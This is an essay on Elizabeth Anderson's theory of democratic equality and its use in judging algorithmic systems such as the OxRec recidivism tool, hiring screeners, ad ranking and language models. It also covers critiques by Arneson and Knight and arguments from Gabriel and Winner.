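# Democratic equality as a standard for judging algorithmic systems

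## Algorithmic systems and the standards used to judge them

An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, selects or generates, together with the organisation and rules that put its output into effect. Banks use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, courts to help set the terms of release before trial, and social media companies to choose what each user sees next. People judge these systems by several rival standards. One of the less familiar is democratic equality, the view in political philosophy that justice requires people to relate to one another as equal citizens.

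The organisation belongs in the definition because the same software can be harmless in one office and harmful in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool that wrongly marks Black prisoners as high-risk more often than white prisoners. That seems unfair if the mark keeps people in prison, but much less so if it brings them an offer of useful services.

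### Systems that score people

A scoring system takes facts about a person and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to do something. OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, is a simple and unusually well-documented example. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 to estimate whether a suspect or convict will reoffend, and their staff ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. A probation officer answers thirteen multiple-choice questions about matters such as age, earlier violence, schooling, income, neighbourhood and drug use. Each answer raises or lowers a total. In the formula for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Another formula converts the total into a percentage. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), a 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie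 Justitie en Veiligheid, provides these details and examines the human choices built into the tool.

One of those choices is what to predict. OxRec's designers chose reoffending within one or two years, with separate figures for any offence and for violence. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for American courts, predicts missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*. Designers who choose to predict arrests accept a measure that differs from crime, because arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

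Researchers at Oxford derived OxRec's weights from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers apply those weights two decades later, including to suspects who have not been convicted. When the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch cases, it greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending, so they scaled every result down by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights. The tool was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffend from those who do not. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The inspectorate also found that eleven of the thirteen questions differed in meaning between the Swedish data and Dutch practice. In the Swedish data, for example, people counted as employed if they had four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count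 volunteering and looking after one's children.

A percentage becomes a label only when someone sets a cut-off. For reoffending in general, OxRec's output reads "low" below 30%, "medium" from 30% and "high" from 50%; for violence the boundaries are 10% and 30%. The entry for *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of such systems, describes these boundaries as scientifically based. That can be only part of the story, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a court must detain or release a person whose probability of reoffending is *p*. Call the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended *a*, and the harm of releasing someone who does reoffend *b*. The expected harm of detention is then *a*(1 − *p*) and that of release is *bp*, so detention does less expected harm only when

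*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If wrongful detention is nine times as bad as the other error, the cut-off is 90%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) likewise concludes that the popular 50% cut-off is well motivated when the two losses are identical and the prediction model is correctly specified. It adds that people who set cut-offs have generally ignored this reasoning, although a version for medical decisions dates from 1975. Research can establish how often people with a score of 30% reoffend, but deciding how much worse one error is than the other requires a judgement about what liberty and safety are worth, which cannot be read from data.

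OxRec's labels do not detain anybody by themselves, so their consequences depend on how people use them. The officer may follow the score or depart from it with reasons, and the result goes into a report that the client, the prosecutor and the judge all receive. According to the Algorithm Register, the tool supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. But the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the organisations encouraged staff in some situations to adopt the score, and that an internal podcast compared an officer's unaided judgement to tossing a coin. It also found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison since 2018. The inspectorate simulated all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, and about 21% landed in the wrong category for general reoffending, more often too low than too high. The rate among actual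 clients could be higher or lower, because the simulation counted possible answers rather than real people. The inspectorate did not examine how far the scores influenced the advice or the courts. The probation organisations have since decided to pause the tool.

Some scoring systems are harder to inspect than the PSA. R Street (2023), an American think tank, could list all nine factors the PSA uses. But for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, it could give only broad categories, such as family and employment, because the specifics are a trade secret.

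Deciding what to predict is harder for employers, since "a good worker" is much vaguer than "a new arrest". Specialists call the chosen outcome the target variable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants software to sort applications and must first decide what a good employee is. In an example from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a police department that chooses the number of arrests will favour applicants who would be good at making arrests and will gradually fill up with them. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) compares three other possible targets, which are past scores from human screeners (plentiful, but only a proxy for quality), hiring managers' ratings, and later performance on the job. According to research that *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) reviews, one defensible target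 can produce wider gaps between groups in selection rates than another.

When hiring software gives an applicant a low score, a human may never read the application. A plaintiff suing Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates, alleges that it blocked him from more than a hundred jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). There is firmer evidence that the same people can be rejected repeatedly when many employers buy from one supplier. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3 million applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended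 for rejection from all ten, which is more than chance would produce.

### Systems that rank what people see

A ranking system orders items for a viewer, such as posts in a feed, pages in a search result, or the advertisements beside them. Its stakes are easier to miss because nobody is turned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes systems that allocate benefits and burdens from those that provide information, and notes that most of the scholarship concerns allocation.

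*A More Equal Future* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) gives the example of a social media company that earns its money from advertising. Its engineers use past clicks to predict the probability that a user will click on an advertisement. Women on the platform click more on short-term service and administrative jobs, and men click more on longer-term blue-collar jobs that pay better. The company did not create this pattern, but its system will show women the worse-paid jobs, and their clicks on those jobs will become new data that reinforce the pattern. The only cut-off is the amount of room on the screen, but it means that some people never hear of a job they might have wanted.

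The example is invented, but researchers have measured similar effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and engineering. The advertisers meant it to reach men and women alike, but it reached more men, perhaps because other advertisers were paying more for women's attention. If that explanation is right, the disparity could arise without anyone at the firms involved intending it. The encyclopedia also reports Sweeney's finding that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to bring up a result about an arrest record than searches for white-sounding ones.

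### Systems that converse

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of a word should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it so that its replies better match human raters' preferences or a set of written guidelines.

Language models involve the same kinds of choices as other algorithmic systems, but the choices are less visible. A model first learns to predict the next word, and its replies are then shaped by the developers' idea of a good answer. Someone picks the raters, writes their instructions and decides how much text in each language to include. A company that filters out dangerous requests must also decide how suspicious a request has to be before the filter blocks it, and a stricter setting turns away more people with innocent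 questions. The consequences depend heavily on where the model is used. The same model may help a pupil with homework, explain a ballot measure to a voter or draft a benefits office's letters. Language models can also be combined with other kinds of system. An employer can have one score applications, and a search company can put a generated answer above its ranked results.

### Just results and the right to decide

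It is a fact that OxRec's software swapped two formulas, but deciding whether probation officers should use such a tool at all requires a normative standard. A normative standard is a principle about how something ought to be, which people can use to judge actual cases as better or worse. Without one, a list of the choices inside a system only describes the system.

In *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the political philosopher Ted Lechterman distinguishes principles of justice from principles of legitimacy. Principles of justice evaluate social conditions and concern "what the rules should be", while principles of legitimacy evaluate the process behind those conditions and concern "who makes the rules". A company could run a feed that treats every group justly and still have no right to decide alone what a whole country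 reads, and an elected council could adopt a scoring tool by a fair vote but get unjust results from it.

The question of legitimacy arises even in routine decisions about how to use the PSA. Each locality draws up its own grid matching the tool's scores to conditions of release, such as monthly check-ins. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that representatives of the agencies involved draw up the grid, and lists judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, court and detention staff, and victim services. Only the defence lawyers on this list speak for the people who will live under the conditions. If a former defendant asked why she had no say in the grid, showing that it was sensible would not answer her question.

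Lechterman thinks philosophers of technology have focused on whether results are just and neglected who has the right to decide. He thinks democratic control is required mainly of the institutions that set people's basic rights, duties and opportunities. Private associations are otherwise free to organise themselves as they like, so not every firm has to be run by vote. This distinction is hard to apply to some software. One shop's hiring software is plainly a private matter, but a vendor's software that screens millions of people for many employers may not be.

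### The common standards, and another question

Most public argument about algorithmic systems relies on a few standards. One is accuracy and overall benefit, by which a system is good if its predictions are mostly right and using it does more good than the alternative. This standard matters because a careless guess about reoffending can deprive someone of their freedom or put them in danger. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, reflected this concern when they asked the government whether it was responsible to drop proven risk factors from tools that predict reoffending for fear of discrimination. But accuracy is not a sufficient standard. The legal scholar Ben Eidelson, in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), points to objections that grow stronger as predictions improve. If a society distributes the chance to acquire merit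 unjustly, a system that detects merit perfectly will pass the injustice on.

Statistical measures of fairness compare groups, for instance by checking whether a system wrongly flags Black and white defendants equally often. There are many such measures, and some of the most natural ones conflict. Individual rights, by contrast, protect each person regardless of group averages. Examples include the right not to lose a job because of one's race and the right to challenge a decision and be heard.

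None of these standards directly addresses how a system affects citizens' standing towards one another. Simons and Frankel come close when they propose to regulate machine learning by how it affects people's ability to take part in public life as equals, with stricter duties for those who control access to housing than for those who sell wedding cakes. If people judged an algorithmic system by whether it lets them live and govern together as equals, they might naturally make five demands: equal opportunity in the decisions that systems help to make, deliberation in which citizens have a comparable chance of being heard, room to reflect critically on their own beliefs and aims, explanations for those whom a decision affects, and participation in how systems are designed and run.

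## What democratic equality means

Judging whether a system lets people live and govern together as equals requires knowing what living as equals involves. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed an answer, which she called democratic equality, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She spends much of the paper attacking the egalitarian philosophy of its time, and her objections help explain the theory she offered instead.

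### Ending oppression and building a community of equals

Anderson begins with the hierarchies that egalitarian movements have fought. In a slave society or a caste system, people of higher rank claimed a right to command those below them, shut them out of social life and take their labour without giving anything back. Differences in wealth accompanied these hierarchies, but the inequality itself was a relation between superiors and inferiors. Egalitarian justice therefore has the negative aim of ending oppression, meaning relationships in which some people dominate, exploit, marginalise, demean or use violence against others, and the positive aim of creating a community whose members stand in relations of equality.

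Anderson thinks a theory of justice must address both oppression and citizenship. A theory limited to oppression might ignore women who hit a glass ceiling on the way to top management, because they are among the more privileged members of society. One limited to citizenship might ignore men's control over women's sexuality at home, since a woman under such control may still be able to vote.

Anderson has a democratic community in mind, and she defines democracy as "collective self-determination by means of open discussion among equals", under rules that everyone can accept. Elections are only part of this. To be an equal in discussion, a person must be entitled to take part, others must recognise a duty to listen and respond, and nobody should have to grovel for a hearing. Anderson allows people to shut someone out only on narrow grounds, such as a proven refusal to discuss fairly. A country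 could therefore hold fair elections and still fall short because its officials never answer complaints from the poorer districts.

Anderson argues that people need equality in order to be free, though philosophers often present the two as rivals. Someone who lives at another person's mercy does not govern her own life, even if she signed the contract that put her there. Anderson also argues that people whom everyone shuns can do very little of what they want, because most of it involves other people. This is her reply to libertarians, who tend to count people as free when the law permits them to act and nobody interferes.

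Democratic equality belongs to a family of views known as relational equality, which treat equality as a kind of social relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) contrasts this family with distributive egalitarianism, which requires equal shares of some good, such as resources or welfare. People can have equal shares without relating to each other as equals. For example, a footman might earn as much as the lord he serves but still have to bow to him and use the back door.

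### The quarrel with luck egalitarianism

Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" for the distributive view she rejects. Its defenders, among them Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson, hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck rather than choice. They distinguish brute luck, which affects people regardless of their choices (such as being born blind), from option luck, which is the outcome of a risk someone knowingly took (such as losing at a casino). They think society should compensate people for bad brute luck but may leave them to bear the results of their gambles. The view is appealing because people don't deserve the advantages or disadvantages they get from their genes and parents.

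According to Anderson, luck egalitarians fail to treat citizens with equal respect in three ways. They abandon people whose misfortune is their own fault, or rescue them for the insulting reason that they are too foolish to run their own lives. They help the unlucky on the ground that the unlucky are inferior to others. And they have officials make intrusive judgements about how people have lived in order to decide who deserves help.

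Her example of workers in dangerous jobs illustrates the charge of abandonment. Eric Rakowski, the most uncompromising of the luck egalitarians she discusses, treats injuries to miners, fishers and firefighters as bad option luck. He reasons that workers who knew the risk and chose the job anyway must bear the losses themselves, so other citizens owe an injured miner no publicly subsidised medical care.

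Anderson tests this argument by imagining one person saying it to another. She borrows the test from Cohen, who held that a reason for a policy must still justify it when any participant in the economy offers it to any other. Suppose the people who use the metal tell the miner that his crushed legs are the result of his own gamble. He took the risk partly on their behalf, because they wanted the metal and somebody had to dig it out. Anderson concludes that whoever does a job must receive benefits that secure the conditions of their freedom, given the risks of the work. An economist might answer that dangerous jobs already pay more because of the danger. On Anderson's argument, higher pay would be enough only if it left injured workers able to live as equals.

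Carl Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) replies that nobody on Anderson's list proposes to leave people in the street. Even Rakowski allows that compulsory insurance may be justified on paternalistic grounds. Anderson anticipated this reply, so she objects to paternalism as well as to abandonment. But Knight also gives a reason for compulsory insurance that doesn't insult anyone. A humane society will treat uninsured people when they get hurt, so it may tax everyone for health care to stop careless people from living at the expense of careful ones.

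That is a good reason for public health care, and it brings the two sides close together in practice. But it rests on a duty to treat injured people whether or not they are at fault, and Knight accepts that luck egalitarianism here "gives way to urgent need". Anderson (1999) had already made a related point in a reply to other critics. If luck egalitarians soften their view, they must say how badly off a person who took a risk may become, and she suspects that any credible answer will come from outside their theory. Her own answer is that people should not, in general, become so badly off that they can no longer stand as equals.

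The charge of contempt needed more revision. Anderson illustrates it with imaginary letters from a State Equality Board. In one, the board tells the untalented that productive people will share what their vastly superior abilities have made. In her reply, she grants that compensating people for misfortune is not insulting in itself. It becomes insulting when the misfortune is other people's low opinion of them, or when claimants must prove that they are incapable and have not simply chosen to work less. Knight sees nothing humiliating in having to prove this, and compares it to an insurer's demand that claimants tell the truth. But unlike an insurer checking whether a house burned down, the official in Anderson's example has to ask whether the claimant lacks talent.

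The critics have a stronger case about judging responsibility. Arneson (1999) describes a park rescue team that can save only one of three groups. Some schoolchildren are caught in a blizzard nobody foresaw, some climbers knowingly chose a hazardous route, and some tourists ignored the warning signs and drank on the way. The numbers and risks are the same for each group, and the park is about to close, so the choice will not affect how later visitors behave. Arneson thinks it is obvious that the climbers and the tourists have a weaker claim to rescue because of what they did.

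Anderson agrees that the children should be rescued first, but because adults have special responsibilities towards children. She also accepts that people who followed the rules may have priority over people who abused them. But if there are enough rescuers, she thinks it would be unjust to leave the drunk hikers to die, and that they should be saved and then fined. She rejects even this limited use of responsibility in allocating scarce organs, because it would force gravely ill people to compete over who had led the better life. Her two answers are consistent only if breaking a posted rule differs from having lived unwisely. That distinction is reasonable, but it means her theory limits judgements of responsibility rather than eliminating them.

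### What people need in order to stand as equals

Anderson's positive theory uses the economist Amartya Sen's concepts of functioning and capability. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy, reading or taking part in community life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, given one's means, traits and social surroundings. A woman who owns a wheelchair in a town without ramps has the resource but lacks the capability to get around. Anderson argues that citizens owe one another the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to function as equals, and she groups the main ones under three aspects of life.

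| Aspect of life | What each person must be able to get |
|---|---|
| As a human being | Food, shelter, clothing and medical care; knowledge of one's own situation and options; the ability to deliberate about means and ends; enough self-confidence to think and judge for oneself; freedom of thought and movement |
| As a participant in production | Access to the means of production; education that develops one's talents; free choice of occupation; the right to make contracts; fair value for one's labour; recognition of one's contribution |
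| As a citizen | The vote and freedom of speech; freedom of association; public spaces, transport, post and telecommunications; private space; acceptance by others, including being able to appear in public without shame |

The table's last row uses a broader idea of citizenship than usual. Anderson includes all of civil society, meaning the parts of social life that are open to the general public and are not part of the state bureaucracy. This covers shops, theatres, hospitals, broadcasting and the internet, as well as firms, because they sell to the public and hire from it. She credits the American civil rights movement with establishing this broader understanding. People who can vote are still second-class citizens if restaurants and employers turn them away because of their race.

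The row on being human also covers more than physical survival. Someone who has plenty to eat but no way to learn what her options are, or who has come to believe that she cannot trust her own judgement, lacks something that justice guarantees. Anderson mentions feminists' efforts to overcome the low confidence and self-esteem that women often experience when they absorb norms of femininity. She adds that people cannot act responsibly at all without real options, awareness of those options, skill in deliberating and enough self-respect to trust their own judgement. She does not specify, though, how much deliberative ability a person needs or what counts as damaging it.

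Anderson guarantees effective access to these functionings, and people may decline to use it. For example, a believer may join a religious group that discourages political activity. Society may also make a decent income depend on work, so long as the person is able to do the work, can find a job and can combine it with other duties, such as caring for children. The guarantee therefore leaves room for wages and incentives, which the economy needs to produce what citizens owe one another.

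People are entitled to whatever they need to stand as equals, and some need more than others. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but people need not have the same amount of money, and someone who cannot walk may need more of it to move around the same town. Even access to public buildings can differ a little. If a person in a wheelchair takes an extra minute to get into city hall, Anderson does not think this compromises her standing as a citizen.

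The guarantees last for a whole life. Anderson contrasts them with "starting-gate" theories, under which everyone gets a fair start but can then lose everything. Nobody can sign away their basic freedoms, so a contract to become a slave is void. Anderson answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that this rule rests on what people owe each other, so nobody may enslave another person, even with that person's permission.

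A lifelong guarantee does not cover every loss. A smoker with lung cancer is entitled to treatment, no matter how foolish it was to smoke, but not to compensation for lost enjoyment or for her relatives' reproaches. The state may tax cigarettes to cover the cost of treatment, so that smokers pay in advance. Charging them after they fall ill could leave them without the means to live as equals.

### Card-playing and literacy

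Democratic equality does not guarantee many of the things people care about, and Anderson uses card-playing as an example. Some people care very much about playing cards well, but society does not owe them lessons, because being bad at cards does not make a person oppressed and citizens do not need the skill. Literacy is different, because someone who cannot read will struggle to take part in civil society as an equal. In the United States, Anderson writes, the guarantee covers reading in English but not foreign languages or obscure literary theory. In another country, a citizen might need to read more than one language.

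Under democratic equality, what people are owed does not depend on how much they want it. A girl who uses a wheelchair might prefer the fairground to the classroom, but excluding her from school would still be more disrespectful than excluding her from the fairground. Similarly, democratic equality does not entitle anyone to admiration, gourmet food or the means for expensive forms of worship.

The difference between card skill and literacy depends on how a society works. Anderson says that a society can and should be arranged so that skill at cards does not affect a person's status. If employers began to hire by card skill, her theory could support either teaching everyone to play or stopping employers from hiring that way. She discusses a similar choice about a harmless birth defect that leads people to shun those who have it. The state could pay for surgery, but other things being equal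 she would prefer to change the social norm, because offering surgery suggests that the fault lies in the person.

### Rawls's use of the phrase, and other accounts of relating as equals

John Rawls had already used the phrase "democratic equality" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for a combination of two principles about social and economic inequality. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with equal talent and ambition have equal prospects of reaching desirable positions. The difference principle permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls ranks these principles strictly, as Arneson explains in *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* (2023). Equal basic liberties come before both, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle, so no gain in income for the poorest could justify a loss of fair opportunity.

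Anderson's theory is less demanding about income than Rawls's. Suppose a reform would raise the poorest group's yearly income from £20,000 to £20,100 and cut the next group's from £30,000 to £27,000. Rawls's difference principle favours the reform because the poorest gain something. Anderson objects to large losses for the lower middle in exchange for trifling gains for the poorest, and if £20,000 is already enough for people to live as equals, she would not require the reform. Rawls uses "democratic equality" to mean a rule for distributing positions and income, while Anderson uses it to mean a whole theory of justice based on social relations.

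Other relational egalitarians describe equal relations differently. Samuel Scheffler, in *The Practice of Equality* (2015), focuses on how people decide things together. In an egalitarian relationship, each person is disposed to give the other's important interests as much weight as their own. A couple who always moved house for the husband's career would fall short of this, even if they shared their money equally. Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) starts from the complaint a person can have against being someone else's social inferior. Kolodny argues that democracy helps address this complaint by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions.

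Anderson centres her account on a list of goods, but neither of these philosophers does. The difference matters most for influence. Kolodny's complaint can arise whenever one citizen has more opportunity for influence than another, whereas Anderson usually asks whether each person has enough. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* (2023) combines several of these ideas. In its definition, people live as equals if their social identity carries no stigma, others respect them and regard them as equals, nobody is disposed to discount their significant interests, and nobody has the power to dominate them.

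### Unchosen disadvantage above the threshold

Arneson's main objection is to how Anderson's theory treats people above the threshold of basic capability. He considers a tax policy on which the interests of people far above the threshold conflict with those of people just above it. He thinks justice favours the worse-off group, but that Anderson's theory gives no reason to favour either.

Arneson's own view is a form of prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the larger it is and the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. This can be modeled simply by adding up the square roots of people's levels of well-being. A gain of 21 for someone at 100 then counts as much as a gain of 41 for someone at 400, because each raises the square root by one. On this view, inequality matters at every level of well-being. Arneson adds that a gain matters somewhat less if the recipient is responsible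 for being badly off, though he does not say how much less.

In *Democratic Equality and Relating as Equals* (2010), Arneson describes the kind of society Anderson advocates in attractive terms. It has no caste or domination, people treat each other with civility, and each has enough to be a full member. His description allows large differences in how well people's lives go, including differences nobody chose.

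Knight goes further and reads the guarantees as a bare minimum that offers people at best "the status of the lower working class". He argues that above that minimum, parents could pass on any amount of wealth to their children, and class divisions would persist at every level.

Anderson replies that the threshold is the core of her view but not all of it. The more easily the rich can turn money into political influence, the stronger the case for reducing great inequalities of wealth, for example through steeply progressive taxes. She also sees the economy as a joint product, which supports better pay for those who earn least. Executives could not make so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones, so part of their output depends on low-paid workers. Taxing everyone at the same rate raises a further question of fairness, because it burdens an ordinary family more than a billionaire.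 But she sees no injustice in the wealth gap between her own comfortable family and Bill Gates's, provided that the very rich do not buy elections or oppress people.

Part of Knight's criticism rests on a misreading. He writes in a note that Anderson makes no argument about money turning into political power, but her original paper says that acceptable inequality depends partly on how easily income converts into the social bases of self-respect and influence over elections. A guarantee against exclusion from shops, jobs and public life is also less modest than he suggests. His point about inheritance is harder to answer. Two well-educated adults might both be able to vote, work and appear in public without shame, while one inherits a large business and the other inherits nothing. If the heir's money buys neither power nor status, Knight still objects to the inequality but Anderson does not.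 Such cases are probably rarer than the objection implies, since wealth tends to bring influence. Where they occur, people who think that unchosen advantages are unfair in themselves will find her theory incomplete.

### How much is enough

Arneson also describes a dilemma about how much counts as "enough." A low threshold makes the theory ignore too much of what happens above it, while a high one makes keeping everyone at it very expensive. Some people have such severe disabilities that no amount of money would bring them up to the threshold, and others could reach it only at enormous cost to everyone else. A theory that guarantees the threshold unconditionally seems to forbid weighing these costs.

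Anderson answers that universal equal standing is an ideal on which a society may compromise at the margins. To decide which compromises are reasonable, she proposes a contractualist test, under which people must be able to justify the principle behind a compromise to each other as equals, and above all to those it leaves worst off. The test sets no numerical limit, but it rules out some reasons. A city could not justify leaving out audible crossings by telling blind residents that nobody else needs them. It might be able to justify a delay by explaining that rebuilding every junction at once would force the hospital to close, and then showing them a timetable.

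For everyday goods, Anderson looks to social norms. The clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local expectations and the climate, and she maintains that officials can find this out without comparing the poor with the rich. Knight objects that the better off set those expectations. He argues that raising everyone to that standard of respectability means pitying the people who fall below it, which is what Anderson accuses luck egalitarians of doing.

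Anderson's discussion of the birth defect gives part of an answer, because it treats the norms themselves as open to criticism. If only people in expensive clothes can get a job interview, citizens can challenge that expectation as well as provide suits. This reduces the pity involved but makes "enough" harder to define, since people must first decide which norms are worth keeping. The theory is clear about votes, basic literacy and exclusion from public places, but much less clear about how much schooling or money a person needs. She leaves some of these choices to democratic legislation, which is reasonable if citizens already have a fair say. If they don't, the people with too little may be outvoted on how much they need.

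### Whether equal relations matter only for their effects

Arneson's most basic disagreement with Anderson is about why equal relations matter. He thinks they are valuable because of their effect on people's well-being. If perfect equality between people left them living avoidably miserable lives, he thinks society should bring back some inequality to improve those lives. On his view, a relationship is oppressive only if it has an oppressive effect on well-being. He allows that Anderson's ideals might be good means to prioritarian ends in modern conditions.

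Anderson responds with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down racially segregated schools. The court cited research suggesting that segregation made Black children feel inferior and interfered with their learning. Even if the children had been so strong in spirit that segregation did them no psychological harm, Anderson thinks it would still have been wrong because it branded them as inferiors.

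Anderson also describes a case in which separating the children would not violate racial equality. If a contagious flu gave Black children a mild cold but threatened to kill white children, a school could separate them until the epidemic passed. In her view, equality limits the reasons on which a state may act, and saving children's lives is an acceptable reason but contempt is not.

The example is persuasive against anyone who thinks that segregation was wrong only because it hurt. It is less decisive against Arneson, who understands well-being as achieving what is objectively worthwhile in a human life, rather than as feeling good. He could therefore say that a child whom the state brands as inferior has a worse life even if she never suffers from it. But the more he counts equal standing as part of a good life, the less his view differs from Anderson's about what is wrong with segregation.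 He would still let a large enough gain in well-being outweigh the loss of standing, whereas Anderson would not.

Arneson has since become more sympathetic to relational views. In *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* he supports both relational and welfare-based egalitarianism but still finds the welfare-based kind more appealing. He points out that a society could fully meet Rawls's relational ideal while its members' lives went very badly, because that ideal protects people's freedom to pursue a good life but does not count whether they achieve one. The same worry applies to Anderson's view, though less strongly, because her list includes food, medical care and decent work.

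*Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* argues that people have a duty to live as equals, whatever the consequences for welfare. The good effects of equal relations are also a reason to want them, but supporters of rival theories can accept that reason too. The duty gives less guidance when people state it in terms that nearly everyone accepts. Few would deny that citizens should respect one another, but a town cannot decide from that alone whether to build a library or a bus route. Anderson's list gives more guidance because it names particular goods, such as education, transport and the ability to deliberate, which also gives critics more to dispute.

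## Why a theory of equality between citizens applies to technology

Anderson wrote about how people treat one another, and machines barely appear in her paper. Anyone who wants to judge a risk score or a news feed by democratic equality therefore needs an argument that connects the two. One version has four premises:

1. Citizens owe one another the social conditions they need to stand as equals.
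2. Those conditions depend on institutions of the state and of civil society.
3. Within those institutions, algorithmic systems now help to decide who gets what and who gets a hearing.
4. People could have designed those systems differently.

The conclusion is that citizens can hold the people who build, deploy and regulate algorithmic systems to the standard of democratic equality.

Anderson supplies the first two premises. She starts from the idea, common in social contract theory, that a liberal state exists to secure its members' freedom. A democratic state is its citizens acting together, so she concludes that citizens owe each other this freedom. In her view, nobody has it without standing as an equal. The second premise follows from her broad idea of civil society, which includes telephone networks and the internet.

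The fourth premise matters because injustice requires that someone could have acted differently. A hailstorm may ruin one farmer and spare the next, but nobody has treated the first farmer unjustly. If lending software could work in only one way, people could still ask whether banks should use it, but they could not blame its designers for how it works.

However, the argument has a gap, because the duty in its first premise belongs to all citizens together, while its conclusion is about particular companies and officials. For example, citizens together owe every child an education, but that doesn't oblige a bakery to run a school. The argument therefore needs a reason why a software firm bears part of the common duty, and Simons and Lechterman give different ones.

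### Algorithmic systems as parts of institutions

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, defends a claim close to the third premise. He begins with Rawls, who applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society. The constitution, property law, the economy and the family together form this structure, which sets people's basic rights and divides the benefits of cooperation. Outside it, people are largely free to pursue their own aims.

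Rawls mentions technology only three times in *A Theory of Justice*. Gabriel thinks this is a mistake, because the institutions in the basic structure consist of people and machines working together. Courts, lenders and welfare agencies all depend on software, and the software changes how they work. Gabriel borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that credit scoring, unlike an engineer's study of a bridge, can affect what it measures. When a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, lenders charge that person more, which makes a default more likely.

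Gabriel then argues that AI meets both of Rawls's conditions for bringing a practice under principles of justice. The first is that the practice helps to maintain "background justice". A long series of individually fair deals can add up to so much inequality that some people must accept whatever terms the rich offer them, so a just society needs institutions that keep correcting this inequality. Systems such as credit scoring, which use people's past choices to determine their future options, can either help with this correction or make the inequality worse. The second condition is that the practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Software that can end someone's food subsidy plainly has such an effect.

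Gabriel also applies Rawls's principles to AI, including the difference principle, which would require a system to make the worst-off as well off as it can. Anderson's theory doesn't require this, and the bridging argument needs only Gabriel's point about scope. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) also adopts this point for teaching ethics to engineers, arguing that technology shapes markets, laws and the family.

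Gabriel is less certain about search engines and recommendation systems, which influence whose views are heard. These systems probably affect people profoundly, but he finds it unclear whether they play a role in background justice, and calls the case for extending the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". Anderson's theory applies to them more easily because she already counts communications systems as part of civil society. A feed that makes one group of citizens' views hard to find therefore raises a question of equal standing, whether or not the feed is part of the basic structure.

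### Designs that could have been different

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), makes the best-known case for treating technical design as a political matter. It distinguishes two ways in which a technology can be political. Sometimes a particular design settles a dispute within a community that another design would have settled differently. Other technologies seem to require a certain arrangement of power to work at all. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command in any country that has one. The bridging argument relies on the first way, in which the design could have been different. If AI were like the bomb and could only run under rigid central control, citizens could refuse to have it but couldn't make it more equal.

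Winner's most famous example concerns Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner reports that some two hundred overpasses on Long Island were deliberately built too low for twelve-foot buses. He says this kept poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach. But Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, concludes that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads. The example is still used, for instance by Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), who discuss it before turning to the algorithms of social media.

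The premise doesn't depend on the Moses example. Winner also describes two kinds of automated machine tool that the historian David Noble was studying. The tools had similar electronic and mechanical parts, but the choice between them had major consequences for the balance of power between managers and workers on the shop floor. Andrew Feenberg, whom Gabriel lists among the forerunners of his own approach, developed the general point in *Questioning Technology* (1999) that technical considerations seldom leave only one workable design, so social interests help to select among the workable ones.

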